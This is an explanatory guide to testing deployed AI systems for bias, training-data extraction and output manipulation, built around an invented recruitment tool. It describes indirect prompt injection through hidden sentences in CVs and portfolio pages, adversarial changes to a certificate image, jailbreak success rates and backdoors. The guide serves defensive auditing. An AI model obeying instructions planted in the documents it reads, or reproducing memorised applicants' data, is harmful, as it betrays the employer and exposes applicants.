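# Testing whether crafted inputs can bias, reconstruct or alter a model's outputs

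## What it means to bias, reconstruct or alter a model's output

Testing an AI model from outside means sending it constructed inputs and studying its outputs, without needing to know how the developer built it. Auditors do this to look for discrimination in automated decisions, privacy researchers to find out whether a model reveals its training data, and security teams to find out whether an outsider can steer it. They look for inputs that bias the model's judgements, reconstruct data from its training, or alter its output to one that somebody else has chosen.

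A probe is an input built to test for one of these effects. The target system, which receives the probe, is the deployed model as users encounter it, together with its prompts, filters, tools and data sources. This system can behave differently from the model alone. For example, a filter may block something the model would let through, and a document store may reveal information the model never learned.

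An invented recruitment tool can illustrate these effects. An employer has taken a language model (a model that produces text) and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on several years of past applications. The model reads incoming CVs and ranks the candidates. A separate image classifier examines scanned certificates and flags likely forgeries. Recruiters see the ranking and the flags. Applicants see neither, but they write the CVs and upload the scans, so most of what the tool reads comes from people the employer has never met. Real screening software has already led to legal claims. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

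### How a deployed model answers

Suppose a recruiter asks the tool whether a candidate should go through to interview. The application around the model joins the question to the employer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the text of the CV. Software then cuts the whole into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position in the text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

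pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, "yes" would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The system then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A filter may block or rewrite the answer before the recruiter sees it.

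The random choice is the obvious reason one input can give two answers. At a temperature of 1, the tool in this example would output "no" in about one in four runs of the same question.

A model can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, where the system always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

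The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. On a shared server the order depends on how many requests the machine is handling together, and that changes with the traffic from other users. When the company's engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order stayed fixed whatever the load, all 1,000 answers came out identical. (The repair slows the server down. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.)

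A tester who sends queries to somebody else's server cannot make that repair and cannot always set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave users no temperature setting. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs of four models small enough to fit on a single graphics processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those close to 0 or 1 moved much less. For the recruitment tool, this means that borderline candidates are the most likely to get a different result when the same application is run again.

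### Models that classify and models that generate

The image classifier has a fixed list of labels, here "genuine" and "forged". It scores each label, and the application compares the score with a threshold, without any random choice. A language model instead builds its output token by token and can produce any text.

The line between classifiers and language models is not sharp, since a language model that may only answer "yes" or "no" is doing a classifier's job. But it still takes instructions in ordinary language, which a simple image classifier does not. A sentence in a CV might therefore change what the language model does, whereas the classifier would process the same sentence written across a certificate just as more pixels.

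### The three effects

Biasing a model means shifting its judgements with something that should not affect them. The term covers two things that need separate tests.

Bias can mean unequal treatment of groups, as when a hiring tool ranks a CV lower after the name at the top changes from a man's to a woman's. An internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's", according to a 2018 report that *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites.

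Bias can also mean a systematic shift caused by an irrelevant cue, whether or not it involves groups. Suppose a recruiter using a model to screen candidates mentions that a colleague was inclined to reject the candidate. If such remarks cause the model to reject qualified people it would otherwise have passed, they have biased it. A colleague's opinion could count as evidence, so the tester has to judge whether the cue is irrelevant to the job before the test starts.

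Reconstructing means recovering training data from a model's behaviour. In extraction, the tester gets the model to reproduce training data it has memorised. For example, the tester types the opening words of a past job application, and a language model continues with the applicant's real address. Reconstruction also includes attacks that recover less complete information. In membership inference, the tester judges from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. This can be damaging when the record is a job application that the applicant's current employer does not know about. In model inversion, the tester uses the model's outputs to infer typical or individual features of the training data.

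An address in the output does not by itself prove reconstruction. The model may have copied it from the CV under review, since language models often repeat text from their input, or it may have generated a plausible address. To account for the second possibility, tests for memorisation compare the probability a model gives to a text with how predictable that text is anyway.

Altering a model's output means making the model produce an output that an attacker has chosen. For example, an applicant might make barely visible changes to a few pixels of a forged certificate so that a classifier accepts it as genuine. A small, bounded change like this is called a perturbation. The equivalent for a language model is prompt injection, in which the applicant hides an instruction to the model in a CV and the model follows it instead of the recruiter's instructions.

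Biasing and altering both change a model's answer, so the success rule, the written criterion for whether an output counts as the effect, must distinguish them. The rule for altering names an output in advance, and each attempt either produces it or fails. The rule for bias concerns a tendency across many cases, so no single output can meet it.

### What the tester can see

Black-box access usually means that the tester sees only the model's final answers. Grey-box access adds scores or token probabilities, and white-box access extends to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

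More access mostly makes a tester's measurements more precise. If a remark lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, a tester who sees the probabilities notices at once, while one who sees only answers has to run the question many times to notice that "no" has become more common. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about estimating a model's performance. With the weights, a tester can also calculate which pixels of a certificate would change the classifier's score the most. Developers have reasons to limit access, since token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and white-box access carries a greater risk of theft.

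The names for these levels of access are not fully settled. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for access that includes token probabilities, some of the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and document stores, but not the weights or training data. An employer could easily have every log from its recruitment tool without seeing any token probabilities. It is therefore safer to list what the tester saw than to rely on a label such as "grey-box".

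### Where the effects sit in NIST's taxonomy

The standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems comes from the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It divides systems into predictive AI, such as the certificate classifier, and generative AI, such as the language model. It then sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage the system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. For generative systems, it adds a fourth category, misuse, in which the attacker wants the system to do something its owner has forbidden.

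Changing the pixels of a certificate is evasion, an attack on integrity. Black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Reconstructing training data is a privacy attack. Vassilev and colleagues caution that model inversion yields images resembling the training images but cannot directly recover the originals.

The hidden sentence in the CV is an indirect prompt injection, because the applicant plants it in material that the recruiter later gives to the tool. If the recruiter typed it, it would be direct. The weakness behind both is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, the decades-old flaw that lets text typed into a web form run as a database command. Prompt injection appears under all four headings, since the same technique can disable a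 system, falsify its answers, leak its data or unlock forbidden uses. (In June 2025 NIST's record page noted an error on the first page of the taxonomy's index, so class numbers are best checked against the main text.)

The taxonomy has no separate class for bias because it leaves out failures that occur without an adversary, such as a model marking down women's CVs when nobody has attacked it. Deliberately planting a cue to bias the model would be an attack on the system's integrity.

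Poisoning falls outside the three tests because it tampers with training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples, and in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself. Either can target a few chosen cases or install a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong output whenever it appears in an input. A tester working from outside might happen to find a backdoor but could not show from the outputs how it got there. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, similarly lists data poisoning under training and both evasion and prompt injection under input.

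The distinction is less clear when a system keeps learning from user input. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users corrupted it within a day. If the employer retrains its tool every year on that year's applications, any test applications submitted this year will help train the next version.

### Comparison with a matched control

A tester cannot detect any of the three effects from an output alone. If the tool rejects the candidate in 7 out of 10 runs with the remark about the doubtful colleague, the tester can't tell what effect the remark had. The tester needs a matched control, which is an input that differs from the probe only in the feature under test and is run through the same procedure. Here it could be the same CV and question, with a remark of equal length saying that the colleague is on leave. If the tool again rejects the candidate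 in 7 out of 10 runs, the candidate was probably weak and the original remark made no visible difference. If it rejects the candidate in only 1 out of 10, the gap must be due to the remark or to chance, and how far the tester can rule out chance depends on the number of runs.

The other effects need their own controls. For extraction, the tester uses the opening of a similar application that never entered the training data. For the hidden sentence, the tester puts a harmless sentence in the same place in the same CV. The doctored certificate needs two controls. The tester submits the forged scan before the change, to check whether the classifier would have passed it anyway, and the same scan with a random change of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have worked. The security foundation OWASP, in its guide *AI security testing*, also advises testers to confirm first that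 safeguards work under normal conditions, because otherwise they cannot distinguish a safeguard that fails under attack from one that never worked.

Gao and colleagues applied the principle to hiring. They gave 14 language models pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings, identical except for a name typical of Black or of white Americans, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the candidate with the white-sounding name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. Both candidates got the same answer in the remaining pairs, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The 13 models from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in the opposite direction. An earlier audit with real CVs had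 found no detectable bias, but those CVs also differed in education, experience and skills, so Gao and colleagues argue that it could hardly isolate the effect of race.

The researchers set the temperature to zero and treated every decision as deterministic, though the experiment at Thinking Machines gives reason to doubt that assumption. The pairing still protects the main result, because accidental changes of answer should affect both names about equally, and the observed split was far from equal, at 953 to 443.

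Accidental differences matter more when testing for a kind of harm that averages hide. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one of the later models, gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but its net gap was only 3 points because most of those differences offset one another. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) counts a score that changes with the name alone as a harm even when no group loses on average, because the individual candidate has still faced an arbitrary decision. The tester cannot tell from these pairs how many of the 3,643 differences were due to the name and how many to rounding. To separate the two, the tester needs another control, which is to run the same candidate twice under the same name.

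## Planning the test

A matched control is useful only if the tester decided beforehand what to compare and how large a difference would matter. The tester also has to choose whose records or attempts the result should apply to, which version of the system to probe and when to stop. Writing these decisions down before sending the first probe prevents the tester from adjusting them later to suit the results.

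### A claim that a result could refute

The claim "The recruitment tool resists manipulation" is too vague to test, because its defenders could dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. A testable claim specifies the input, the output and a number, such as "A hidden sentence in an unqualified candidate's CV raises the rate of interview recommendations by less than 5 percentage points, compared with a harmless sentence in the same place." A rise of 20 points over enough runs would refute that claim.

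One counterexample is enough to disprove some claims. If the employer believes that no applicant can trick the tool into recommending them, a single CV that reliably does so disproves this. Even after a thousand failed attempts, some untried CV might still work. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as an "existence proof", as in this example, and using it as a measurement. The single CV is enough reason to start fixing the tool, but it can't show how often the trick works or whether this year's tool is safer than last year's.

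### The threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for measurement as a success rule, a population of goals and a set of conditions. They developed it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but they note that tests for memorisation and stereotyping can take the same form. The success rate in a test estimates the probability that, under the stated conditions, an attempt at a goal drawn at random from the population meets the success rule.

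The success rule has to measure what the tester cares about. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. For the recruitment tool, "recommends an interview for a candidate without the required licence" is precise and relevant. The rule is distinct from the judge that applies it, and the tester has to measure the judge's mistakes separately.

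The population determines how far the result generalises. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. Among the ten about political activities, they found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. A high success rate on those ten is therefore weak evidence of how often a model breaks the policy. A tester of the recruitment tool could make a similar mistake by writing twenty absurdly weak CVs, since a real applicant who wants to cheat may be only slightly underqualified.

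The conditions cover the access level, the attempt budget and what the adversary knows. The attempt budget can change a result completely. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed, a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 model had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older one. But the new attack drew 392 responses for each goal and the older one drew a single response. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

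1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison cannot show which attack is better. In their own experiment on a smaller Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature and succeeded with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study reached 88% on that model, although that study used a different judge.

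An applicant might get ten tries at one employer's tool by applying for ten vacancies, and would learn only whether each application led to an interview. But if the supplier sells the tool to other companies, an attacker could buy a copy and practise without limit. The testers should state in the plan which of these attackers they assume.

The plan should also state the attacker's skills. OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security, gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester assumes that nobody can steal the model, and querying it reveals no altered images that are both harmful and feasible. But the plan assumes an attacker who is a machine-learning expert with several days available, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse pictures and uses it to search for altered images. One of these also causes a harmful error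 in the original model, so the system fails a test it would have passed if the plan had assumed a less skilled attacker.

### Mapping the entry points

An entry point is any route by which text or images reach the model. OWASP advises testers to list every one before they begin, including user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other AI agents. Suppose the employer has connected the recruitment tool to a store of job descriptions and interview notes, and to a program that opens the portfolio pages candidates link to. The map would look like this:

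| Entry point | Who can write to it | What a tester could try there |
|---|---|---|
| Question box | Recruiters | An irrelevant remark, or the opening of a past application |
| Uploaded CV | Applicants | A different name, or a hidden instruction |
| Scanned certificate | Applicants | A perturbation |
| Document store | Staff, and applicants whose words staff copy into notes | A misleading note, or a hidden instruction |
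| Portfolio page | Applicants, even after submitting the application | A hidden instruction |

For the document store, OWASP recommends planting test material with the access a real attacker would have, for example by uploading it to a shared drive, and letting it go through normal processing. Pasting the text into the model's prompt would skip the file converter, which might remove hidden text, and the search step, which might never retrieve the document. The tester should therefore confirm that the document reaches the model before checking whether the model acts on it. OWASP also advises testing long conversations separately, because an attack that fails in one message may succeed over several.

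Leaks can also happen in ordinary use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise with its Korean counterpart that tested whether AI agents could complete multi-step tasks in common situations without leaking sensitive data. In a comparable test of the recruitment tool, a recruiter would ask for a routine summary of one candidate and check it for details about another.

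### The model alone or the whole system

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes output testing, which treats the application as a single black box, from component testing, which examines its parts. A tester can examine a part on its own, or remove it and see how the application's behaviour changes. Component testing can reveal faults even when the application's answer is correct, such as the retrieval of irrelevant documents.

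To support a claim about what applicants can do, the tester needs to test the whole system with its filters switched on. If the hidden sentence has no effect, the tester has evidence that this combination of model, prompt and filters withstands it, but doesn't know which part is responsible, so an employer who later replaces the filter has to test again. If the model follows the hidden sentence when tested on its own, the tester has found a weakness in the model, but the rest of the system may still prevent an applicant from exploiting it.

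For memorised data, it is worth testing both the normal interface and the model itself. A filter can block addresses in the interface, but they remain in the model's weights, where anyone who obtains a copy could extract them. The document store needs a separate check, and OWASP recommends querying it directly under different users' accounts. If it returns a document that the user has no right to see, the system has failed the test, even if the model does not repeat the contents.

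### Fixing and logging the configuration

OWASP advises running tests with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. The tester should record these, along with the temperature, other sampling settings and the date. The public name of a hosted model may not identify the version, because a supplier can update the model without changing the name. Repeating a few fixed inputs at the start and end of each day can help the tester notice a change during testing.

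The log should contain every input, every response and every verdict from the judge. If it contains only the best response to each probe, nobody can work out the success rate for fewer attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the data earlier researchers had logged was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

The plan also needs protection from later edits. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for a language model, published its plan's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also recorded a hash for every script, and their analysis stops if one of those files no longer matches. They acknowledge that only their private records show when they froze the plan. The recruitment tool's tester could fix this by sending the hash to the employer before the main run.

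### Exploring, confirming and stopping

Testers usually need to experiment before they know which probes are worth measuring. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that such experiments are so cheap that researchers can easily run many of them without telling readers. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen. If none of the fifteen had a real effect and each independently had a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

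The remedy is to separate exploratory probing, which produces hypotheses, from a confirmatory run, which tests them under a fixed plan. If a language model acts as the judge, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also calls for fixing the judge's prompt and version, and deciding in advance how to handle refusals to give a verdict.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) separated exploratory from confirmatory testing unusually strictly. Its researchers explored 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026. They ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, xAI's Grok 4.20, which they could not have tested before fixing the plan. They labelled their results on five later models as exploratory.

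An employer needs to test the model it already uses and can't wait for a new one, so the tester can set aside some CVs and past applications at the start and leave them unopened until the confirmatory run. This helps catch probes that work only on the candidates used to develop them. The probes may still be tailored to this particular model, but a real attacker would tailor them too.

When to stop depends on the purpose of the run. A tester searching for any input that works can stop at the first confirmed success, or when the assumed attacker would run out of time or money. To estimate a rate, the tester needs to choose the number of attempts in advance. Checking the results after every ten CVs, and stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing, makes it more likely that a random difference will be mistaken for a real one. Any run should stop early if it starts to affect real candidates.

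### Permission and personal data

The tester needs written permission from the employer and from any other company that hosts the model. It should name the accounts, dates and entry points that the test covers, and a person who can halt the test. Working on a separate copy of the tool keeps invented applicants from pushing real ones down the ranking. If no copy exists, the tester has to label the invented applications so that the employer can delete them before the next retraining.

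A successful extraction test gives the tester somebody's personal data. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) links tests of this kind to the impact assessments that Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for processing likely to put people at high risk. The plan should therefore state who may read the outputs, where the tester will store them and when they will be deleted. A program can often compare each output with the employer's own records and keep only the record number and a "match" or "no match". Storing hashes of the recovered details offers limited protection, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for the same result.

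### The two OWASP procedures

OWASP publishes two sets of instructions that a tester could use as a starting point. Its AI Exchange describes a process, with eight general steps and more detailed ones for particular attacks. Its AI Testing Guide, which reached version 1 in November 2025, is closer to a catalogue. OWASP's repository for the guide lists 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. A condensed version on GitHub, mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, gives an objective, an approach, warning signs and remedies for each test. (It advertises 44 tests, but its own numbering also adds up to 32.)

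| Step | AI Exchange | AI Testing Guide, as condensed by mastepanoski | What the tester must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set objectives, study the system, identify threats and attackers | Choose from tests in four layers | The claim, and the result that would refute it |
| Probes | Collect known attacks, set aside those with acceptable risks, adapt the rest | Use the types of input listed for each test | Which population the probes represent |
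| Success | Pair each input with a detection method where possible | Look for listed signs, such as different treatment of demographic groups | The exact rule, and how to check the judge |
| Running | Use production settings and run the test several times | Follow the listed approach | The number of runs and the matched controls |
| Verdict | Fail the system if the harm is unacceptable given its likelihood | Compare the behaviour with the listed signs | The threshold |
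| Afterwards | Fix the problem, then retest regularly | Apply the listed remedies | Which changes should trigger a retest |

The Exchange is more useful for running a security test, but the Testing Guide covers more kinds of failure. The Testing Guide includes tests for unequal treatment of groups and for membership inference, and the Exchange's testing section has no procedure for either.

With either one, the tester still needs a careful success rule. In one example from the Exchange, the tester asks for a named person's phone number and counts any series of digits as a detection. A date, a salary or an invented number would therefore count. For the recruitment tool, a better rule would count a detection only if the output contains the complete phone number from that person's application and the application was not in the input.

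### Open-source tools

Several tools can send and score probes automatically. For altered inputs to classifiers, OWASP lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox, along with TextAttack for models that process text. For language models, it lists Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, which test for direct prompt injection, and Promptfoo, which it says covers indirect prompt injection. OWASP's comparisons date from late 2024, so a tester should check what the current versions cover.

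PrivacyGuard, an open-source tool from Meta, runs membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. It measures how much data they recover and how well they distinguish training records from others.

Bias is harder to test with a ready-made tool. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot, a general toolkit for benchmarks and red teaming, but IMDA doesn't recommend a standard benchmark for bias in decisions or for data leakage, because the definition of fairness and the sensitive data both differ from one application to the next. The tester of the recruitment tool will therefore have to build pairs of CVs and collect past applications, whichever software they use to run the test.

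### A plan for the recruitment tool

The four tests below cover the three effects. The 5-point limits represent the largest change the employer is willing to tolerate.

| Test | Claim | Success rule | Population | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing remark | A colleague's reported doubts raise the rejection rate by less than 5 points, compared with a remark that the colleague is on leave | The tool answers "no" | Applicants who meet every written requirement | A recruiter asks once per candidate and sees only the answer |
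| Extraction | The tool completes past applicants' addresses no more often than those of similar people outside the training data | The street and house number both match the record | All applications used for fine-tuning | A recruiter enters the opening of an application, without the address, up to ten times |
| Hidden instruction | A hidden sentence raises the share of candidates recommended by less than 5 points, compared with a harmless sentence | The tool answers "yes" at least once | Applicants who lack a required qualification | Each candidate applies ten times, with either sentence, and learns only whether an interview follows |
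| Altered certificate | A crafted change gets less than 5 points more forgeries accepted than a random change of the same size | The classifier answers "genuine" | Forgeries that the classifier flags before any change | The attacker can train a substitute classifier but cannot query this one |

The remaining decisions apply to all four tests:

- **System:** The tester uses a copy of the deployed tool with its filters on, records the full configuration and repeats the extraction test on the bare model.
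- **Exploration:** The tester develops probes on one set of CVs, scans and past applications, and keeps a second set unopened for the confirmatory run.
- **Freeze:** The employer receives a hash of the plan, the scripts and the judge's instructions before the confirmatory run begins.
- **Stopping:** The tester calculates the number of attempts in advance and stops early only if the test affects real candidates or reveals data about people outside the sample.
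- **Data:** Two named people may read the extraction outputs. They delete the text after checking the matches and keep only record numbers and verdicts.

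## How many attempts to run and what the counts show

The plan for the recruitment tool does not yet specify how many attempts each test needs. The number depends on how rare an effect the tester wants to be able to find and how much each extra attempt adds to the evidence from earlier ones.

### The chance of at least one success

The formula for at least one success follows from the chance that every attempt fails. If a hidden sentence works with probability p each time, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts (where the result of one does not change the chances of the others) all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one succeeds:

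P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this gives 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

The same formula gives the number of attempts a test needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a tester needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an effect that occurs 1% of the time, and about 3,000 if it occurs 0.1% of the time. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss the rarer effect in 59% of runs.

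Attempts are often not independent. At temperature zero, submitting the same CV a hundred times mostly repeats one result. The sentence also works more easily in some CVs than in others. Suppose it succeeds in 1% of attempts overall. If every CV has the same 1% chance, ten attempts each will get 9.6% of candidates through. If the sentence always works in one CV out of a hundred and never in the rest, ten attempts each will get only 1% through.

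Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and estimate its two parameters, α and β, from a limited number of attempts at each goal. In their model, the share of goals still unmet after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), which is much slower than (1 − p)ᴺ. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted parameters apply only to the kind of goals tested. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used a mixture of beta distributions and, with only five trials per task, came close to the results of 80.

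Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from earlier ones. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 probes, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different operator to start over without using anything from the first. If an applicant rewrites the hidden sentence after every rejection, the ten applications are also a single trial.

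### Intervals, and what zero successes leave open

A success rate from a limited number of attempts needs an interval around it. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also known as the exact interval, contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. For x successes in n attempts, its 95% limits are the rates that satisfy:

- P(x or more successes, if the rate is the lower limit) = 2.5%
- P(x or fewer successes, if the rate is the upper limit) = 2.5%

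Statistical software solves both equations directly. The interval does not rely on a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when successes are rare.

Kaur applies it to a result from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. In a test with 328 prompts, four led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which matters more to users.

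With zero successes, the lower limit is zero, and the tester can use the full 5% for the upper limit. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. If the hidden sentence fails in all 300 attempts, the 95% upper limit is 0.99%. (A two-sided interval would put it at 1.22%, so the tester should state which one they used.)

If the success rate is at the limit of about 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an applicant limited to ten attempts has a 9.5% chance. To bring the limit on the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 5%, the tester would need about 5,840 attempts without a success.

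A run of failures is also weak evidence if the procedure would have failed against a vulnerable system. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a positive control, a system known to have the weakness, such as an earlier version of the recruitment tool that followed hidden sentences. The tester also needs to know how often the procedure succeeds against systems with an acceptable level of risk. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is risky by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

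### Many attempts with few CVs

Suppose the 300 failures came from 30 CVs submitted ten times each. If each CV always gets the same result, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Usually, results from the same CV are only partly correlated. A common measure of how much information this correlation removes is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per CV and ρ is the correlation between results from the same CV. With ten attempts per CV and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 attempts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones.

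Kaur advises against putting that smaller number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which assumes a whole number of independent attempts, and recommends a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. Another method is to resample whole CVs many times and see how much the result varies. This doesn't work when every CV fails every time, because every resample then gives exactly zero. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, notes that an interval with no width in such a case does not mean there is no uncertainty.

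*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the US agency NIST, addresses the same problem for AI benchmarks by analysing the results of 22 language models on three of them. In *New Report*, a web page about the work, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because another sample of questions could have given a different result. The claims about the recruitment tool concern applicants in general, so the tester needs the wider interval. There is a limit to how much submitting the same 30 CVs more often can narrow it.

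The NIST report also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can give each question its own difficulty. These require more assumptions, but they can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models scored about 83% on average on two tasks, one with questions about simple tables and one with logic questions. The models were more consistent on each individual question in the table task, but their performance varied more from one question to another than in the logic task.

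NIST has also drafted broader guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on it until March 31, 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond what they tested.

### Several success rates from one log

Suppose 100 unqualified candidates each submit ten applications with a hidden sentence. The sentence works twice for each of 20 candidates and never for the other 80. The same log yields several success rates:

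| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot: share of attempts that succeed | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Per goal: share of one candidate's attempts that succeed | 2 of 10, or 0 of 10 | 20% for 20 candidates, 0% for 80 |
| Best of 3: share of candidates who succeed at least once in three attempts | 20 × 53.3% of 100 | 10.7% |
| Best of 10: share of candidates who succeed at least once in ten attempts | 20 of 100 | 20% |

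The 53.3% is the chance that three attempts drawn at random from a successful candidate's ten include at least one success. For k attempts drawn from n recorded attempts with c successes, this chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A tester with a full log can calculate it for any k up to n.

The tester cannot use the at-least-once formula to calculate the best-of-10 rate from the one-shot rate, because the successes are concentrated in a few CVs. For a one-shot rate of 4%, the formula gives 34% for ten attempts, but the logged rate is 20%. Even the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower one-shot rate was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

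A tester who tries several hidden sentences can report either the success rate of the best single sentence or the share of candidates for whom at least one sentence worked. The second figure will be at least as high as the first. Picking the best sentence and measuring it on the same CVs tends to overstate its success rate, so the plan keeps a second set of CVs unopened.

### When two success rates are comparable

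Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often draw conclusions that their comparisons of success rates do not support. They set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Measurement validity means that the observed rates accurately measure those quantities.

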